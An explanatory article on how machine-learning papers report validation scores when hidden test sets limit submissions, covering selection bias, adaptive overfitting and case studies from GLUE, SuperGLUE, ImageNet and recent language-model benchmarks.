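# Reporting validation scores when test submissions are limited: comparability and overfitting

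## Validation sets, hidden test sets and submission limits

A machine learning benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule that lets research groups compare their systems on the same questions. Many benchmarks keep the answers to their test questions secret. To get a test score, researchers send predictions to the benchmark's operator, who returns a score, and many operators limit how often each user can do this. Researchers often need more scores than the limit allows, so they compute the rest on a validation set, a separate set of questions whose answers are public, and report those scores in their papers. Often they have already used the same validation set to choose which version of their system to keep.

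### What each part of the data is for

A system that learns from examples can score well on them by memorising them, so that score is a poor guide to how it will handle new ones. Practitioners therefore hold some data back. In their textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) trace this practice to around 1960, when Woody Bledsoe of Sandia Labs received punch cards holding 1,800 handwritten characters from 50 people. Bledsoe trained a recogniser on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other ten, possibly the first use of such a split.

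A training set and a test set are enough for someone who trains one system and measures it once, but hardly any researchers work that way. They have to choose how long to train, how large a correction the system should make after each error (the learning rate), and which of several designs to use. The obvious way to choose is to try the alternatives and see which scores best. These trials should not use the same data as the final measurement, so researchers set aside a third part, the validation set, for them.

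The training set is the data from which the system learns. It is labelled, meaning that each item comes with its correct answer. The validation set, which many papers call the development set or dev set, is separate labelled data that researchers use to compare versions of the system and choose one. They then measure the chosen version on the test set. If the test set is hidden, only the benchmark's operator has the answers, so researchers must make a submission to get a score.

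Choosing between versions by comparing their scores is called model selection. The versions may be different methods, the same method with different settings or prompts, or checkpoints (copies of one system saved at different points in its training). They may also differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the system's random starting state and the order of its training examples.

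### Why choosing spoils the score

By chance, any finite set of questions will make some systems look a little better than they are and others a little worse. If a system wasn't chosen using those questions, its score is an unbiased estimate, which means it is right on average but can be off in any single case. Choosing the version that scores best on the questions biases its score upward, because versions win partly through good luck on those particular questions.

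Suppose two versions of a system would each answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, and that each is equally likely to score 72% or 68% on a validation set, independently of the other. At least one version scores 72% in three cases out of four. If the researcher keeps the version with the higher score, the reported score averages 0.75 × 72 + 0.25 × 68 = 71%. This is one point too high, even though each score was unbiased before the choice and the researcher did not cheat.

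The general argument is short. Let $p_i$ be the true accuracy of version $i$ and $s_i$ its validation score, with $E[s_i] = p_i$, and let $w$ be the version with the highest score. Then

$$E[s_w] = E[\max_i s_i] \ge \max_i E[s_i] = \max_i p_i \ge E[p_w].$$

The selection bias, $E[s_w - p_w]$, is the average amount by which the winner's score overstates its true performance because the researcher chose it for that score. It can't be negative, and it is zero when one version is so far ahead that luck could never change the winner. A fresh set of questions that played no part in the choice gives an unbiased score for the winner. Selection bias also occurs outside machine learning. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates it with a cartoon in which scientists test one colour of jelly bean after another for a link with acne until one colour passes the usual threshold for statistical significance.

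So far, the versions have not changed while the researcher compared them. Hardt and Recht bound the error for this case. With a fresh test set of $n$ items, the error in one system's score is at most of the order of $1/\sqrt{n}$, and for $k$ systems at once the largest error is of the order of $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, which grows very slowly with $k$. These bounds hold only if the set is fresh with respect to all $k$ systems. In practice, a researcher uses each score to decide what to change in the next version, so the later versions depend on the evaluation data and the bounds no longer apply. Overfitting that occurs because earlier scores on a set guided later choices is called adaptive overfitting.

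Hardt and Recht quote a 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart, which calls a long series of refinements guided by repeated tests on the same data "training on the testing data". They also quote the advice of Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. They remark that actual practice is very far from this, since popular test sets are often used for tens of thousands of evaluations.

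### From an honour rule to hidden answers

Dataset makers at first trusted users not to tune their methods on the test set. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) reproduces the instructions for one image dataset, which forbid any use of the test images until the user has finished designing and tuning. The dataset's makers wrote that this "should go without saying". The 2011 text doubts that such a rule can hold, because a poor test score looks like a bug to a programmer, who will naturally try to fix it and run the test again. A doctoral student who can't graduate without a record result has a further reason to retest.

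Hiding the answers prevents the simplest kind of abuse, training on the test set, but repeated use is still a risk because every score returned reveals a little about the answers. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) calls repeated scoring on one fixed set "a slow information leak". Its example is the ARC Prize, a reasoning competition whose organisers had by 2024 reported about 10,000 scores against the same 100 private tasks. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) points out that even if every researcher uses a test set only once, the community as a whole uses it many times, and the top-ranked system may be the one that happens to fit that set. Operators therefore also limit the number of submissions.

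### One submission, step by step

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) is the founding example for language systems. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled nine tasks in understanding English sentences, all based on existing datasets, and set up a website to score systems on them. In one task, MNLI, a system must decide whether the first of two sentences implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

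Many people now download MNLI from Hugging Face's page *GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation benchmark)*. According to the page, the dataset has 392,702 labelled training pairs and two labelled validation files, one with 9,815 pairs from the same kinds of text as the training data and one with 9,832 pairs from other kinds. The two test files are nearly the same size, with 9,796 and 9,847 pairs, but they contain no labels. For example, the test pair "What have you decided, what are you going to do?" and "So what's your decision?" has the placeholder −1 instead of a label.

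The researcher trains several versions on the training pairs and scores each on the validation pairs. This takes a few lines of code on the researcher's own machine and leaves no record anywhere else. The researcher then runs the best-scoring version on the test pairs, which produces a predicted answer for every pair but does not show which predictions are right. After doing the same for the other eight tasks, the researcher uploads the predictions to the GLUE website, where the operator's grading script compares them with the true answers. The site shows a score for each task and the average of the nine, which determines the system's place on the public leaderboard. The researcher learns what percentage of the MNLI predictions were correct but does not see the true answers.

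Wang and colleagues built GLUE from existing datasets, so its test sets are not all strictly hidden. Only four of the nine came with test answers that had never been public in any form. One of the four is MNLI, whose creators supplied the answers privately.

### Two a day, then six a month

Wang and colleagues, who introduced GLUE, limited each user of its website to two submissions per day "to avoid overfitting to the private test data". An appendix to their paper states this limit and reports the best development-set (validation) scores of their baselines as a reference for future work.

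Wang and colleagues trained each of 17 baselines three times, 51 runs in all, and used the development set to choose which runs to keep. For systems that learned all nine tasks together, they kept the run with the best average, which makes sense because one system has to serve every task. For the others, they kept the best run on each task separately. After this selection, the baselines' average development-set scores over the nine tasks ranged from 59.3 to 68.7 out of 100. The average of nine separately chosen bests can never be lower than the best average among the same three runs, and will usually be higher, so the baselines selected task by task had a somewhat better chance to benefit from luck.

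Systems improved on GLUE much faster than its makers had expected. By early July 2019 the best score was 88.4, above the estimated human score of 87.1. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a harder successor with eight tasks and a tighter limit of two submissions a day and six a month, again to limit overfitting to the private test data. Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest, and CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results, reports no meaningful new entries on the SuperGLUE leaderboard since late 2022. Private test sets with submission limits, which the two benchmarks made familiar, are still in use.

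Six test submissions a month are plenty for a team entering one finished system, but very few for researchers trying to find out what works. Even a modest study that compares 10 variants of a method, training each with 5 seeds to distinguish real differences from luck, needs 50 scores.

| Submission limit | Time to obtain 50 test scores |
|---|---|
| GLUE: two a day | 25 days |
| SuperGLUE: six a month | more than eight months |

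If the researcher also tries each variant at four learning rates, the count rises to 200 scores, which would take nearly three years to obtain under the SuperGLUE rule. Other operators have set stricter or looser limits. RAFT, a text-classification benchmark hosted by Hugging Face, evaluates one submission a week, so the 50 scores would take most of a year.

### Where the comparisons go instead

Operators know that researchers need more scores than submission limits allow, and they direct them to local validation. In a thread about the number of submissions allowed in a DrivenData data-science competition, someone replied that the limit was there to prevent overfitting to the leaderboard data. The person added that entrants could run their systems locally as often as they liked, and that those who needed frequent runs should make good training and validation splits of their own. In a similar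 AIcrowd thread, *about the number of submission*, an entrant with five submissions a day asked for 15 or 20 to find out why the test score was so far below the validation score. The organiser answered that the limit was deliberately low because, with many more attempts, the entrant would end up fitting the test set.

Both answers are sound for the test set, but the researcher still needs to compare 50 things, and the limit moves those comparisons onto the unprotected validation set. Its labels are public, nobody counts how often anyone uses them, and a paper's readers usually have to trust the author's account of how many versions were compared. The validation set is also often smaller than the test set. RTE, another GLUE task that asks whether one text implies another, has 277 validation items and 3,000 test items. CommitmentBank, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, has 57 validation items and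 250 test items, so each validation item is worth 1.75 percentage points of accuracy.

Validation scores are meant for choosing between models, and using them only for that does little harm. Problems arise when a paper also reports the score used to choose a model as that model's result. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes this practice as still common and attributes it partly to withheld test answers.

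### Inflated scores and unfair comparisons

A published validation score may be inflated, that is, higher than the system would get on new questions of the same kind. Whether it can be fairly compared with another paper's score is a separate question.

Validation scores can be inflated and still support a correct comparison. Suppose two methods have true accuracies of 80% and 81%, and each gains two points from choosing the best of the same number of versions. The reported scores are 82% and 83%, which are both too high, but the ranking and the one-point difference are correct. If the weaker method instead gains three points because many more versions were tried, while the stronger method's score is a plain average over five seeds and gains nothing, the reported scores are 83% and 81%. The weaker method then ranks first, even though only its score is inflated.

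Inflation is also hard to measure. The validation–test gap, a system's validation score minus its test score, combines selection bias with split mismatch, which is any difference between the two sets in source, label balance or difficulty. Mismatch can make the gap larger or smaller. In the GLUE task WNLI, which asks what a pronoun refers to, some validation items reuse a sentence from the training set with the opposite answer, so a system that memorises its training data gets them wrong. One of the baselines of Wang and colleagues answered only seven of the 71 validation questions correctly (9.9%), even though each question has two possible answers and validation scores had helped to choose the run.

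Whether validation scores are comparable depends on details the scores don't show, especially how many versions each group tried and whether it reported the best or the average. For example, the development-set scores in the GLUE paper are each the best of three, so they aren't directly comparable with a later paper's average over five seeds.

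## Which scores papers report when test submissions are limited

A research group with 50 experimental results and only a handful of test submissions can report validation scores for the experiments and a test score for the finished system, report validation scores alone, or treat the public validation set as its test set. All three practices appear in published papers, often for reasons other than the submission limit.

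### Validation scores for experiments, test scores at the end

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020) saved the test set for last when they developed T5, a family of language models from Google. In *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, they compared model designs, training objectives, datasets and sizes, mostly by changing one thing at a time. All but one of their results tables contain validation scores. They say they did this "to avoid performing model selection on the test set", and they do not cite a submission limit.

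Their validation scores are probably a little too high because of how they chose checkpoints. During fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular task, they saved a checkpoint every 5,000 steps for 262,144 steps. They reported the highest validation score among these checkpoints, so each score is the best of about 52. Nearly all the variants had the same number of checkpoints, so comparisons between them are reasonably fair.

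Raffel and colleagues also trained their baseline ten times from scratch to see how much its scores varied by chance. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of one run from the average, was 0.235 points on GLUE and 0.416 on SuperGLUE. Repeating every experiment would have taken too much compute, so they assumed that the other variants varied about as much as the baseline. In each table, they bolded every score within two standard deviations of the best, so readers can see which differences are too small to make much of.

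For the final table, the T5 researchers obtained official GLUE and SuperGLUE test scores for five model sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Submitting each size once would fit within SuperGLUE's limit of six submissions a month. For one benchmark, the reading-comprehension test SQuAD, the table reports validation scores instead, because SQuAD's operator runs each submitted model on its own server, which was not powerful enough for the largest T5 models. The system with the best SQuAD test score also had a published validation score, so the researchers could compare T5's validation scores with that.

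T5's GLUE validation and test averages cover different tasks, so subtracting one from the other does not give the validation–test gap. Only the test average includes WNLI, the pronoun task with misleading validation items.

*RoBERTa* (2019), which improved the training of Google's language model BERT, also reports validation scores for its experiments and test scores for its leaderboard entry, but the two sets of scores come from different systems. For the validation scores, the researchers tried six combinations of settings on each task and reported the median of five random seeds. For the test entry, they searched a slightly wider range of settings and pooled the predictions of five to seven models per task in an ensemble.

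On QNLI, a GLUE task about whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the task also differed between validation and test. The test entry ranked candidate sentences against one another, as other leaderboard entries did, while the validation experiment judged each question-sentence pair separately to allow a direct comparison with BERT. The score was 94.7 on validation data and 98.9 on test data, but because the task differed, we can learn almost nothing from this gap about whether the validation score was inflated.

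### Validation scores alone

Other papers report only validation scores for some or all of their comparisons. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a way to adapt a large model by training a small number of added parameters and keeping the original ones fixed. It compares ways of adapting GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, by their validation accuracy on MNLI. The researchers took the best validation performance from each run, and in their appendix on training settings they don't explain why they used validation data.

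The comparison is still fairly reliable. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all 175 billion parameters, scored 89.5%. The ten LoRA configurations scored between 91.2% and 91.7%, so even the worst was 1.7 points ahead. Picking the best of the ten would have added at most half a point to that lead.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) write in *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* that "a large number of works" report and compare models only on validation data because GLUE and SuperGLUE allow few submissions. They cite four papers from 2021 and 2022 on parameter-efficient tuning, but do not quote any of them giving this reason.

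Chen and colleagues mainly object to early stopping on the same data that supplies the reported score. In early stopping, a researcher checks the validation score during training and stops when it no longer improves, usually keeping the best checkpoint. They found, from papers or code, that several groups used the same data for stopping and reporting. They list LoRA among the methods whose developers used separate data, but this is hard to reconcile with the LoRA appendix, at least for the GPT-3 runs.

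### The validation set as a test set

ImageNet, a collection of photographs that dominated computer vision research in the 2010s, is a long-running case of a validation set used as a test set. Its standard version has 1,000 categories, with about 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images whose labels are not public. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) notes that most papers report accuracy on the validation set, and that researchers commonly use the same set to develop new designs and tune settings. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) still describes evaluation on the validation set as typical.

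*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), says that authors can only use validation performance on ImageNet because the test labels are unreleased, and that this makes evaluation "less trustworthy". The first claim may be too strong, because *Eval Factsheets* (2025), which proposes a standard form for describing benchmarks, lists the test labels as withheld on an evaluation server, which would still let researchers get test scores. The same form calls the 1.2 million training images the "development set", a name that most papers use for validation data, so readers can't rely on the name alone.

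Researchers have also used ImageNet's validation images for training. *DeepID-Net* (2014) describes a system for ImageNet's object detection contest, where the validation images resembled the test images more closely than the training images did. Its developers split the 20,121 validation images into two parts, trained on one and checked performance on the other.

Reporting results on the public validation set causes much less trouble if researchers use other data to choose their models. They commonly do this in two ways.

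Some papers set aside part of the training data for validation and report scores on the official validation set. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) sets aside 50,000 ImageNet training images and uses the official validation images as its test set, because the test labels are not public. For GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2022) sets aside 10% of each training set to decide when to stop training, and reports the mean and standard deviation of ten runs on the original validation set.

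Chen and colleagues also did this, and admitted that the official test sets would have been better, but their study was too big for the submission limits. They compared five methods on 12 tasks, running each method 20 times on eight of the tasks and 10 times on the other four, for a total of 1,000 training runs. One submission can cover all the tasks in a benchmark, but 20 runs of five methods would still need 100 submissions. SuperGLUE's limit is six a month, so that benchmark alone would have taken more than 16 months.

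The other way is to divide the public validation set. *DeLoRA* (2025), which presents a later method related to LoRA, follows an earlier paper in splitting each GLUE validation set into one part for choosing settings and one for reporting results, over five seeds. This uses up no training data, but on a task as small as RTE it leaves few examples for either purpose. *DeLoRA* copies its competitors' scores from the earlier paper, which is reasonable because both papers divide the data the same way.

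Both arrangements prevent a researcher from choosing a checkpoint or a setting based on the same items used to compute the final score. The reported data still isn't completely fresh, because the official validation sets have been public for years and earlier researchers developed many of today's standard methods while looking at scores on them.

### EmbBERT and BERT-Tiny

Bravin, Pavan and colleagues (2025), in *EmbBERT*, introduced a language model that needs 2 MB of memory, small enough for a wearable device. They used the GLUE validation set as their test set because GLUE's test labels are not public and earlier researchers had done the same. They fine-tuned each model for ten epochs (passes through the training data), kept the checkpoint with the highest validation score and averaged the results over five seeds.

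The paper does not state which data it used to choose the checkpoint for GLUE. For datasets with only a training set and a test set, it held back 10% of the training data for validation. If it also did this for GLUE, it chose the checkpoint without using the items on which it reports scores. Otherwise, it used the same items to choose the checkpoint and compute the score.

The comparison with BERT-Tiny, a Google model that needs about ten times as much memory, has a more definite problem because it sets EmbBERT's validation scores against BERT-Tiny's test scores. Bravin and colleagues report GLUE averages of 63.50 for EmbBERT and 63.16 for BERT-Tiny, and conclude that EmbBERT performs best. But all ten BERT-Tiny scores in their table also appear on the page for Google's *BERT Miniatures*, which lists them as scores on the hidden test set.

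Whether a score comes from the validation or test set matters most for WNLI, for which T5's developers chose not to report validation scores. EmbBERT scored 87.61 on the 71 WNLI validation questions, while BERT-Tiny scored 62.3 on the test questions. Without WNLI, BERT-Tiny has the higher average.

The table also seems to contain an error. On MRPC, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, Google reports that BERT-Tiny has an accuracy of 71.1 and an F1 score of 81.1. F1 accounts for both missed and false matches. The EmbBERT table lists 71.1 in a column for F1. Correcting this would also put BERT-Tiny ahead.

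| GLUE average | EmbBERT (validation) | BERT-Tiny (test) |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 63.50 | 63.16 |
| Without WNLI | 60.82 | 63.26 |
| With BERT-Tiny's F1 score for MRPC | 63.50 | 64.16 |

None of these rows is a fair comparison, because the two models still answered different questions. The published scores don't show that the 2 MB model is better than the 20 MB one on GLUE, though coming within a few points of it at a tenth of the size may well be good engineering.

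### What a validation score measures

Two papers can use the same validation set and still report different kinds of scores. Suppose a researcher trains one method with five seeds and gets validation accuracies of 79%, 80%, 80%, 81% and 85%.

| What the paper reports | Score | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| One run, with the seed fixed in advance | 79% to 85% | The average run, but imprecisely |
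| Mean of five runs | 81% | The average run, more precisely |
| Median of five runs | 80% | The middle run; one very good or bad run hardly affects it |
| Best of five runs | 85% | The best validation score to expect from five attempts |

A paper that reports its best run appears five points better than a paper that reports its median, although both use the same method. The best-of-k score, the highest validation score among k trained or evaluated variants, tends to rise with k, so it means little unless the paper gives k.

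Recent papers that use GLUE vary in how many runs they report. *TLoRA* (2026) reports a single run with the seed fixed at 42, because of limited computing power. *RandLoRA* (2025) reports the mean and standard deviation of five runs, though the passage that presents these results does not name the split. *PaPaformer* (2025) averages five seeds on most GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, but only two on MNLI, and uses a single seed on QQP, a task about duplicate questions. The paper's stated reasons are that these two datasets take a long time to train on and that their scores varied little between seeds. This is a sensible way to save computing time, but it means the scores in one row of the results are not equally precise.

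Taking a median or mean over runs doesn't remove the effect of selection within each run. In the GLUE experiments of *LoRA*, each score is the median of five seeds, but the result for each seed comes from its best epoch. The smaller RoBERTa model trained on RTE for 80 epochs, so each of the five results could be the best of 80. If the epoch was chosen using the same items as the reported score, all five results would tend to be too high, and so would their median. *RoBERTa* has a milder form of the same problem. It reports a median over five runs, each trained for at most ten epochs with early stopping on the validation data.

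### Language-model benchmarks since 2024

Developers now often test general language models on benchmarks without fine-tuning the models on each one. They still widely use validation sets for this, mainly on benchmarks whose test answers are not public.

*OLMES* (2024) is a standard for evaluating language models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, and it specifies which split to use for each. It uses test questions from MMLU (a broad exam of academic knowledge), ARC and OpenBookQA (both science questions). It uses validation questions from HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a text), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). An average over the ten benchmarks therefore mixes test and validation scores.

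OLMES is meant both for guiding model development and for comparing finished models. A developer who follows it for both purposes will report results on questions that may already have guided the model's design. But all models evaluated under the standard answer the same questions, which makes their scores easier to compare. OLMES samples 1,000 of the 10,042 HellaSwag validation questions to save computing time. For a model that answers 80% correctly, this gives a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a one-point difference between two models could easily be luck.

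*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, follows this standard and lists the split for HellaSwag and WinoGrande as validation. Its developers also tested each model with two formats for multiple-choice questions and kept the higher score. In one format, the model picks from a list of labelled options. In the other, the evaluation software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each answer. Keeping the higher score inflates the result very little when a model is much better at one format, and more when the two scores are close and luck decides which is higher.

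MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions that combine text and images, is an example of how a developer's score can reach readers without the name of the split it came from. MMMU has 900 validation questions and 10,500 test questions. Its documentation recommends the validation set for debugging, choosing settings and "quick evaluations". A separate "development" set of 150 questions provides worked examples for prompts, so MMMU's development and validation sets are not the same.

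Researchers used to get *MMMU* test scores by submitting predictions to EvalAI, a website that scores them. *MMMU* released its test answers on February 12, 2026, according to its dataset card. Anyone can now compute a test score locally, although the documentation still contains an outdated statement that the answers are withheld.

Many published results cover only the public questions. Stanford AIMS's database page *MMMU_DEV_VAL* has answers from 253 models to the 1,050 development and validation questions. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, divides MMMU results among three pages. Its *MMMU (validation)* page lists four models, led by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with 80.7%, and its *MMMUval* page lists another four, led by a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 VL with 80.6%. Both pages cover the same 900 questions, so the leaders are about one question apart, but neither page lists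 the other's leader. The third page, *MMMU*, lists 62 models, led by Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus with 86.0%, and does not name a split. A reader would have to check each developer's own report to tell whether that 86.0% and Claude's 80.7% are scores on the same questions.

### Why authors use validation data, and how many do

Submission limits are only one of several reasons for reporting validation scores, and few of these papers mention them. Raffel and colleagues reported validation scores to keep the test set out of their model selection. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports test scores where the test set was public. Where it was private, the model was often too large to fit on the test server, a problem that a higher submission limit would not have solved. For private test sets, the paper therefore reports validation scores except on SuperGLUE, TriviaQA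 and PIQA, where it reports test scores for only the largest model in one setting.

Other authors point out that the test labels are not public. This explains why they couldn't compute a test score themselves, but not why they didn't submit predictions. Bravin and colleagues tested six small models with five seeds each. Submitting all 30 runs would have taken 15 days at GLUE's original limit of two a day, which is inconvenient but possible, at least if the site was still accepting entries. They and others also appeal to custom, which is a fairly good reason once most published scores are validation scores, because a newcomer who reports only test scores has little to compare them with.

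No survey appears to have counted how many papers report validation scores, test scores or both. Statements about how common each practice is come from researchers describing their own fields. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* refers to "most papers" and Chen and colleagues to "a large number of works". *On the Effectiveness of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* follows "most previous works" in reporting results on the original validation set, and cites four. These researchers know their fields well and agree that the practice is common, but they don't give a percentage or show whether it is becoming more or less common.

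## The same systems scored on validation and test data

*Sentence Encoders on STILTs* (Phang, Févry and Bowman, 2018) reports validation and test scores in one table for the same methods on all nine GLUE tasks, so readers can check how well the two agree. The paper tests whether a language model does better on a small task if it first trains on a larger, related one.

### Extra training for three language models

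In Supplementary Training on Intermediate Labeled-data Tasks (STILTs), a model pretrained on unlabelled text trains on an intermediate task with many labelled examples before training on the target task. Phang and colleagues tried four intermediate tasks: MNLI; a similar dataset built from captions; identifying duplicate questions in QQP; and detecting sentences in which some words had been swapped. For each GLUE task, they chose the intermediate task, or no intermediate training, that gave the best validation score. They then submitted the chosen models for test scores.

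They did this with Google's BERT, OpenAI's original GPT and an older model, ELMo.

| Model | GLUE average, validation | GLUE average, test | RTE, validation | RTE, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.8 to 82.6 (+1.8) | 80.4 to 81.8 (+1.4) | 70.0 to 83.4 (+13.4) | 70.1 to 80.1 (+10.0) |
| GPT | 75.4 to 77.5 (+2.1) | 74.1 to 76.9 (+2.8) | 58.1 to 67.9 (+9.8) | 56.0 to 69.1 (+13.1) |
| ELMo | 63.8 to 68.0 (+4.2) | 62.2 to 65.9 (+3.7) | 50.9 to 56.3 (+5.4) | 52.3 to 54.4 (+2.1) |

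A reader with only the validation scores would correctly conclude that the procedure helps all three models, and would misjudge the average gain by less than a point. The average gain was smaller on test data than on validation data for BERT and ELMo, but larger for GPT.

The validation comparison favours STILTs. BERT's results on small datasets vary a lot between runs, so for four small tasks, including RTE, Phang and colleagues trained each version 20 times and reported the run with the best validation score. The BERT baseline on RTE is the best of 20 runs, while the STILTs score is the best of five such results, or 100 runs. Since plain BERT is one of the five options, the validation gain can't be negative on any task, though the test gain can. On SST, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, BERT's validation score rose from 92.5 to 93.2 while its test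 score fell from 94.9 to 94.3.

BERT's average gain was 1.8 points on validation data and 1.4 on test data, and RTE accounts for nearly all of the difference. The RTE gain was 3.4 points smaller on test data, which lowers the nine-task average by almost 0.4 points, and the differences on the other eight tasks nearly cancel. RTE has only 277 validation questions, so the standard error of its 13.4-point validation gain is roughly 2 to 3.5 points, depending on how often the two models get the same questions wrong. Selection bias may have inflated that gain, but chance could also explain the whole difference.

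### Where the test baselines came from

Phang and colleagues trained the validation baselines themselves, but their test baselines appear to be other groups' submissions. *BERT* (2018), Google's paper introducing the model, reports the same test scores for the larger BERT as they do, including 60.5 on CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical), 94.9 on SST and 70.1 on RTE. Its scores for OpenAI's GPT also match their GPT baseline. The exception for both models is QNLI, for which Phang and colleagues used an older version of the dataset.

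The test gains therefore include any difference in how the two groups trained the same model. Google chose among four learning rates and "several" restarts, then submitted the larger BERT once. Phang and colleagues used one learning rate but raised the number of restarts on small tasks from 20 to 100 for the test submission.

On CoLA, no intermediate task improved on plain BERT's validation score, so under their selection rule Phang and colleagues submitted plain BERT. It scored 62.1 on the test set against 60.5 for Google's plain BERT, an apparent gain of 1.6 points without the new method. Plain GPT likewise had the best validation scores on CoLA and SST, and their submission beat OpenAI's by 1.8 points on each. Those two differences add 0.4 points to GPT's average test gain, which was 0.7 points larger than its validation gain. GPT's larger test gain is therefore weak evidence that validation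 data understated the benefit of STILTs.

The MRPC test scores for BERT with STILTs are almost certainly in the opposite order from the baseline's. The column contains accuracy and F1, and it lists 85.4/89.3 for the BERT baseline and 89.8/86.7 for BERT with STILTs. *BERT* gives 89.3 as an F1 score, and F1 is higher than accuracy in every validation row. With the second pair reversed, accuracy rises by 1.3 points and F1 by 0.5. In the printed order, accuracy would rise by 4.4 points and F1 would fall by 2.6. The GLUE average is unaffected because it uses the mean of the two scores.

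### Gaps that overfitting did not cause

Plain BERT averages 80.8 on validation data and 80.4 on test data, but its scores on individual tasks differ much more, so the two sets are less interchangeable than the averages suggest.

| BERT without STILTs | Validation | Test | Validation–test gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP, F1 | 88.5 | 72.1 | +16.4 |
| QQP, accuracy | 91.5 | 89.3 | +2.2 |
| WNLI, accuracy | 56.3 | 65.1 | −8.8 |
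| SST, accuracy | 92.5 | 94.9 | −2.4 |
| MNLI, accuracy | 86.2 | 86.3 | −0.1 |

On QQP, accuracy fell by only two points, although F1 fell by 16, which looks like severe overfitting. Wang and colleagues note that the QQP test set has a different mix of labels from the training set, where 37% of the question pairs are duplicates. Their own baselines show the same pattern, with the simplest system trained on QQP alone dropping from 82.0 to 61.4 in F1 and from 85.3 to 81.7 in accuracy.

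F1 depends heavily on how common duplicates are. Suppose a system recognises 90% of duplicates and wrongly flags 8% of other pairs. Among 1,000 pairs with 370 duplicates, it finds 333, misses 37 and raises about 50 false alarms. With $TP$ for duplicates found, $FP$ for false alarms and $FN$ for duplicates missed,

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN} = \frac{666}{666 + 50 + 37} \approx 0.88.$$

If only 150 of the 1,000 pairs are duplicates, the same system finds 135, misses 15 and raises 68 false alarms. F1 drops to 0.76, although the system is just as good at telling the two kinds of pair apart and its accuracy stays between 91% and 92%.

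We can also estimate the share of duplicates in the hidden test set from BERT's published scores. With an accuracy of 89.3%, BERT got 10.7% of the pairs wrong. An F1 of 72.1% then implies that the duplicates it correctly identified make up about 13.8% of all pairs. Anywhere from none to all of its errors could be missed duplicates, so duplicates make up between 14% and 25% of the test set, well below 37%. This change in label balance probably explains most of the fall in F1. The rest reflects the two-point fall in accuracy, which could come from harder questions, overfitting or both.

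On WNLI we can rule out overfitting completely. Phang and colleagues could not get their models to beat chance on this task, so they gave the most frequent answer to every question. This answer is correct for 56.3% of the validation questions and 65.1% of the test questions, so the scores differ by nearly nine points even though the predictions depend only on which answer is more common.

QQP lowers BERT's average GLUE test score by about one point relative to validation, and WNLI raises it by about the same amount, so these two mismatches happen to cancel.

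Validation and test averages can rank the same systems differently. Among the baselines of Wang and colleagues, models trained separately for each task with ELMo word representations had the best validation average, 68.7. A single system trained on all nine tasks, with ELMo and an attention mechanism that relates the words of two sentences, averaged 67.3. On the test set, the single system averaged 70.0 and the separate models 66.4. WNLI caused the reversal. The single system scored only 22.5% on the misleading validation questions, while the separate models scored 56.3%. On the test set, Wang and colleagues gave every baseline the score for always choosing the most frequent answer. Without WNLI, the single system leads on both sets, by 72.9 to 70.2 on validation data and by 70.6 to 66.6 on test data.

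BERT's test score on SST is 2.4 points higher than its validation score, which is harder to explain. Most of Wang and colleagues' baselines scored slightly lower on the test set, as did OpenAI's GPT, so the test sentences aren't simply easier. Part of the difference may arise because Google trained the model behind the test score. For the STILTs version, which Phang and colleagues trained for both scores, the difference is 1.1 points. With about 1,800 test sentences, the standard error of the test score alone is more than half a point.

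### One paper's validation score beside another's test score

Differences between validation and test data do little harm when a paper compares all its systems on the same set. They can reverse a ranking when a reader takes one score from each. Here are two invented methods:

| Method | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A | **84** | 79 |
| B | 86 | **81** |

Method B is two points better than method A on both sets. But if the paper on A reports only its validation score and the paper on B only its test score (both in bold), A appears to be three points better. In this example, that is because the test questions are harder, not because either group has overfitted or chosen a lucky run.

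*BERT* reports results on a standard task of finding names of people, places and organisations in news text. The larger BERT model has an average F1 score over five runs of 96.6 on validation data and 92.8 on test data. A competing system, CSE, has only a test score, 93.1. CSE is 0.3 points ahead on the test set, but a hurried reader who compares its score with BERT's validation score could think it is 3.5 points behind. The paper labels both columns clearly, but someone who copies one number per system into a new table could easily lose the labels.

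Subtracting a typical validation–test gap from validation scores would not make them comparable to test scores, because the gap varies too much. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, Google used the validation set to tune the threshold at which BERT predicts that a question has no answer. BERT still scored higher on the test set (83.1 F1) than on the validation set (81.9 F1), so the subtraction would have moved its validation score further from its test score.

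Even two test averages may not be comparable. The larger BERT has a GLUE average of 82.1 in Google's paper but 80.4 in Phang and colleagues' paper, for what appears to be the same submission. Google's average leaves out WNLI and counts the two parts of MNLI separately. Someone comparing Google's 82.1 with the STILTs average of 81.8 would conclude that the extra training made BERT slightly worse.

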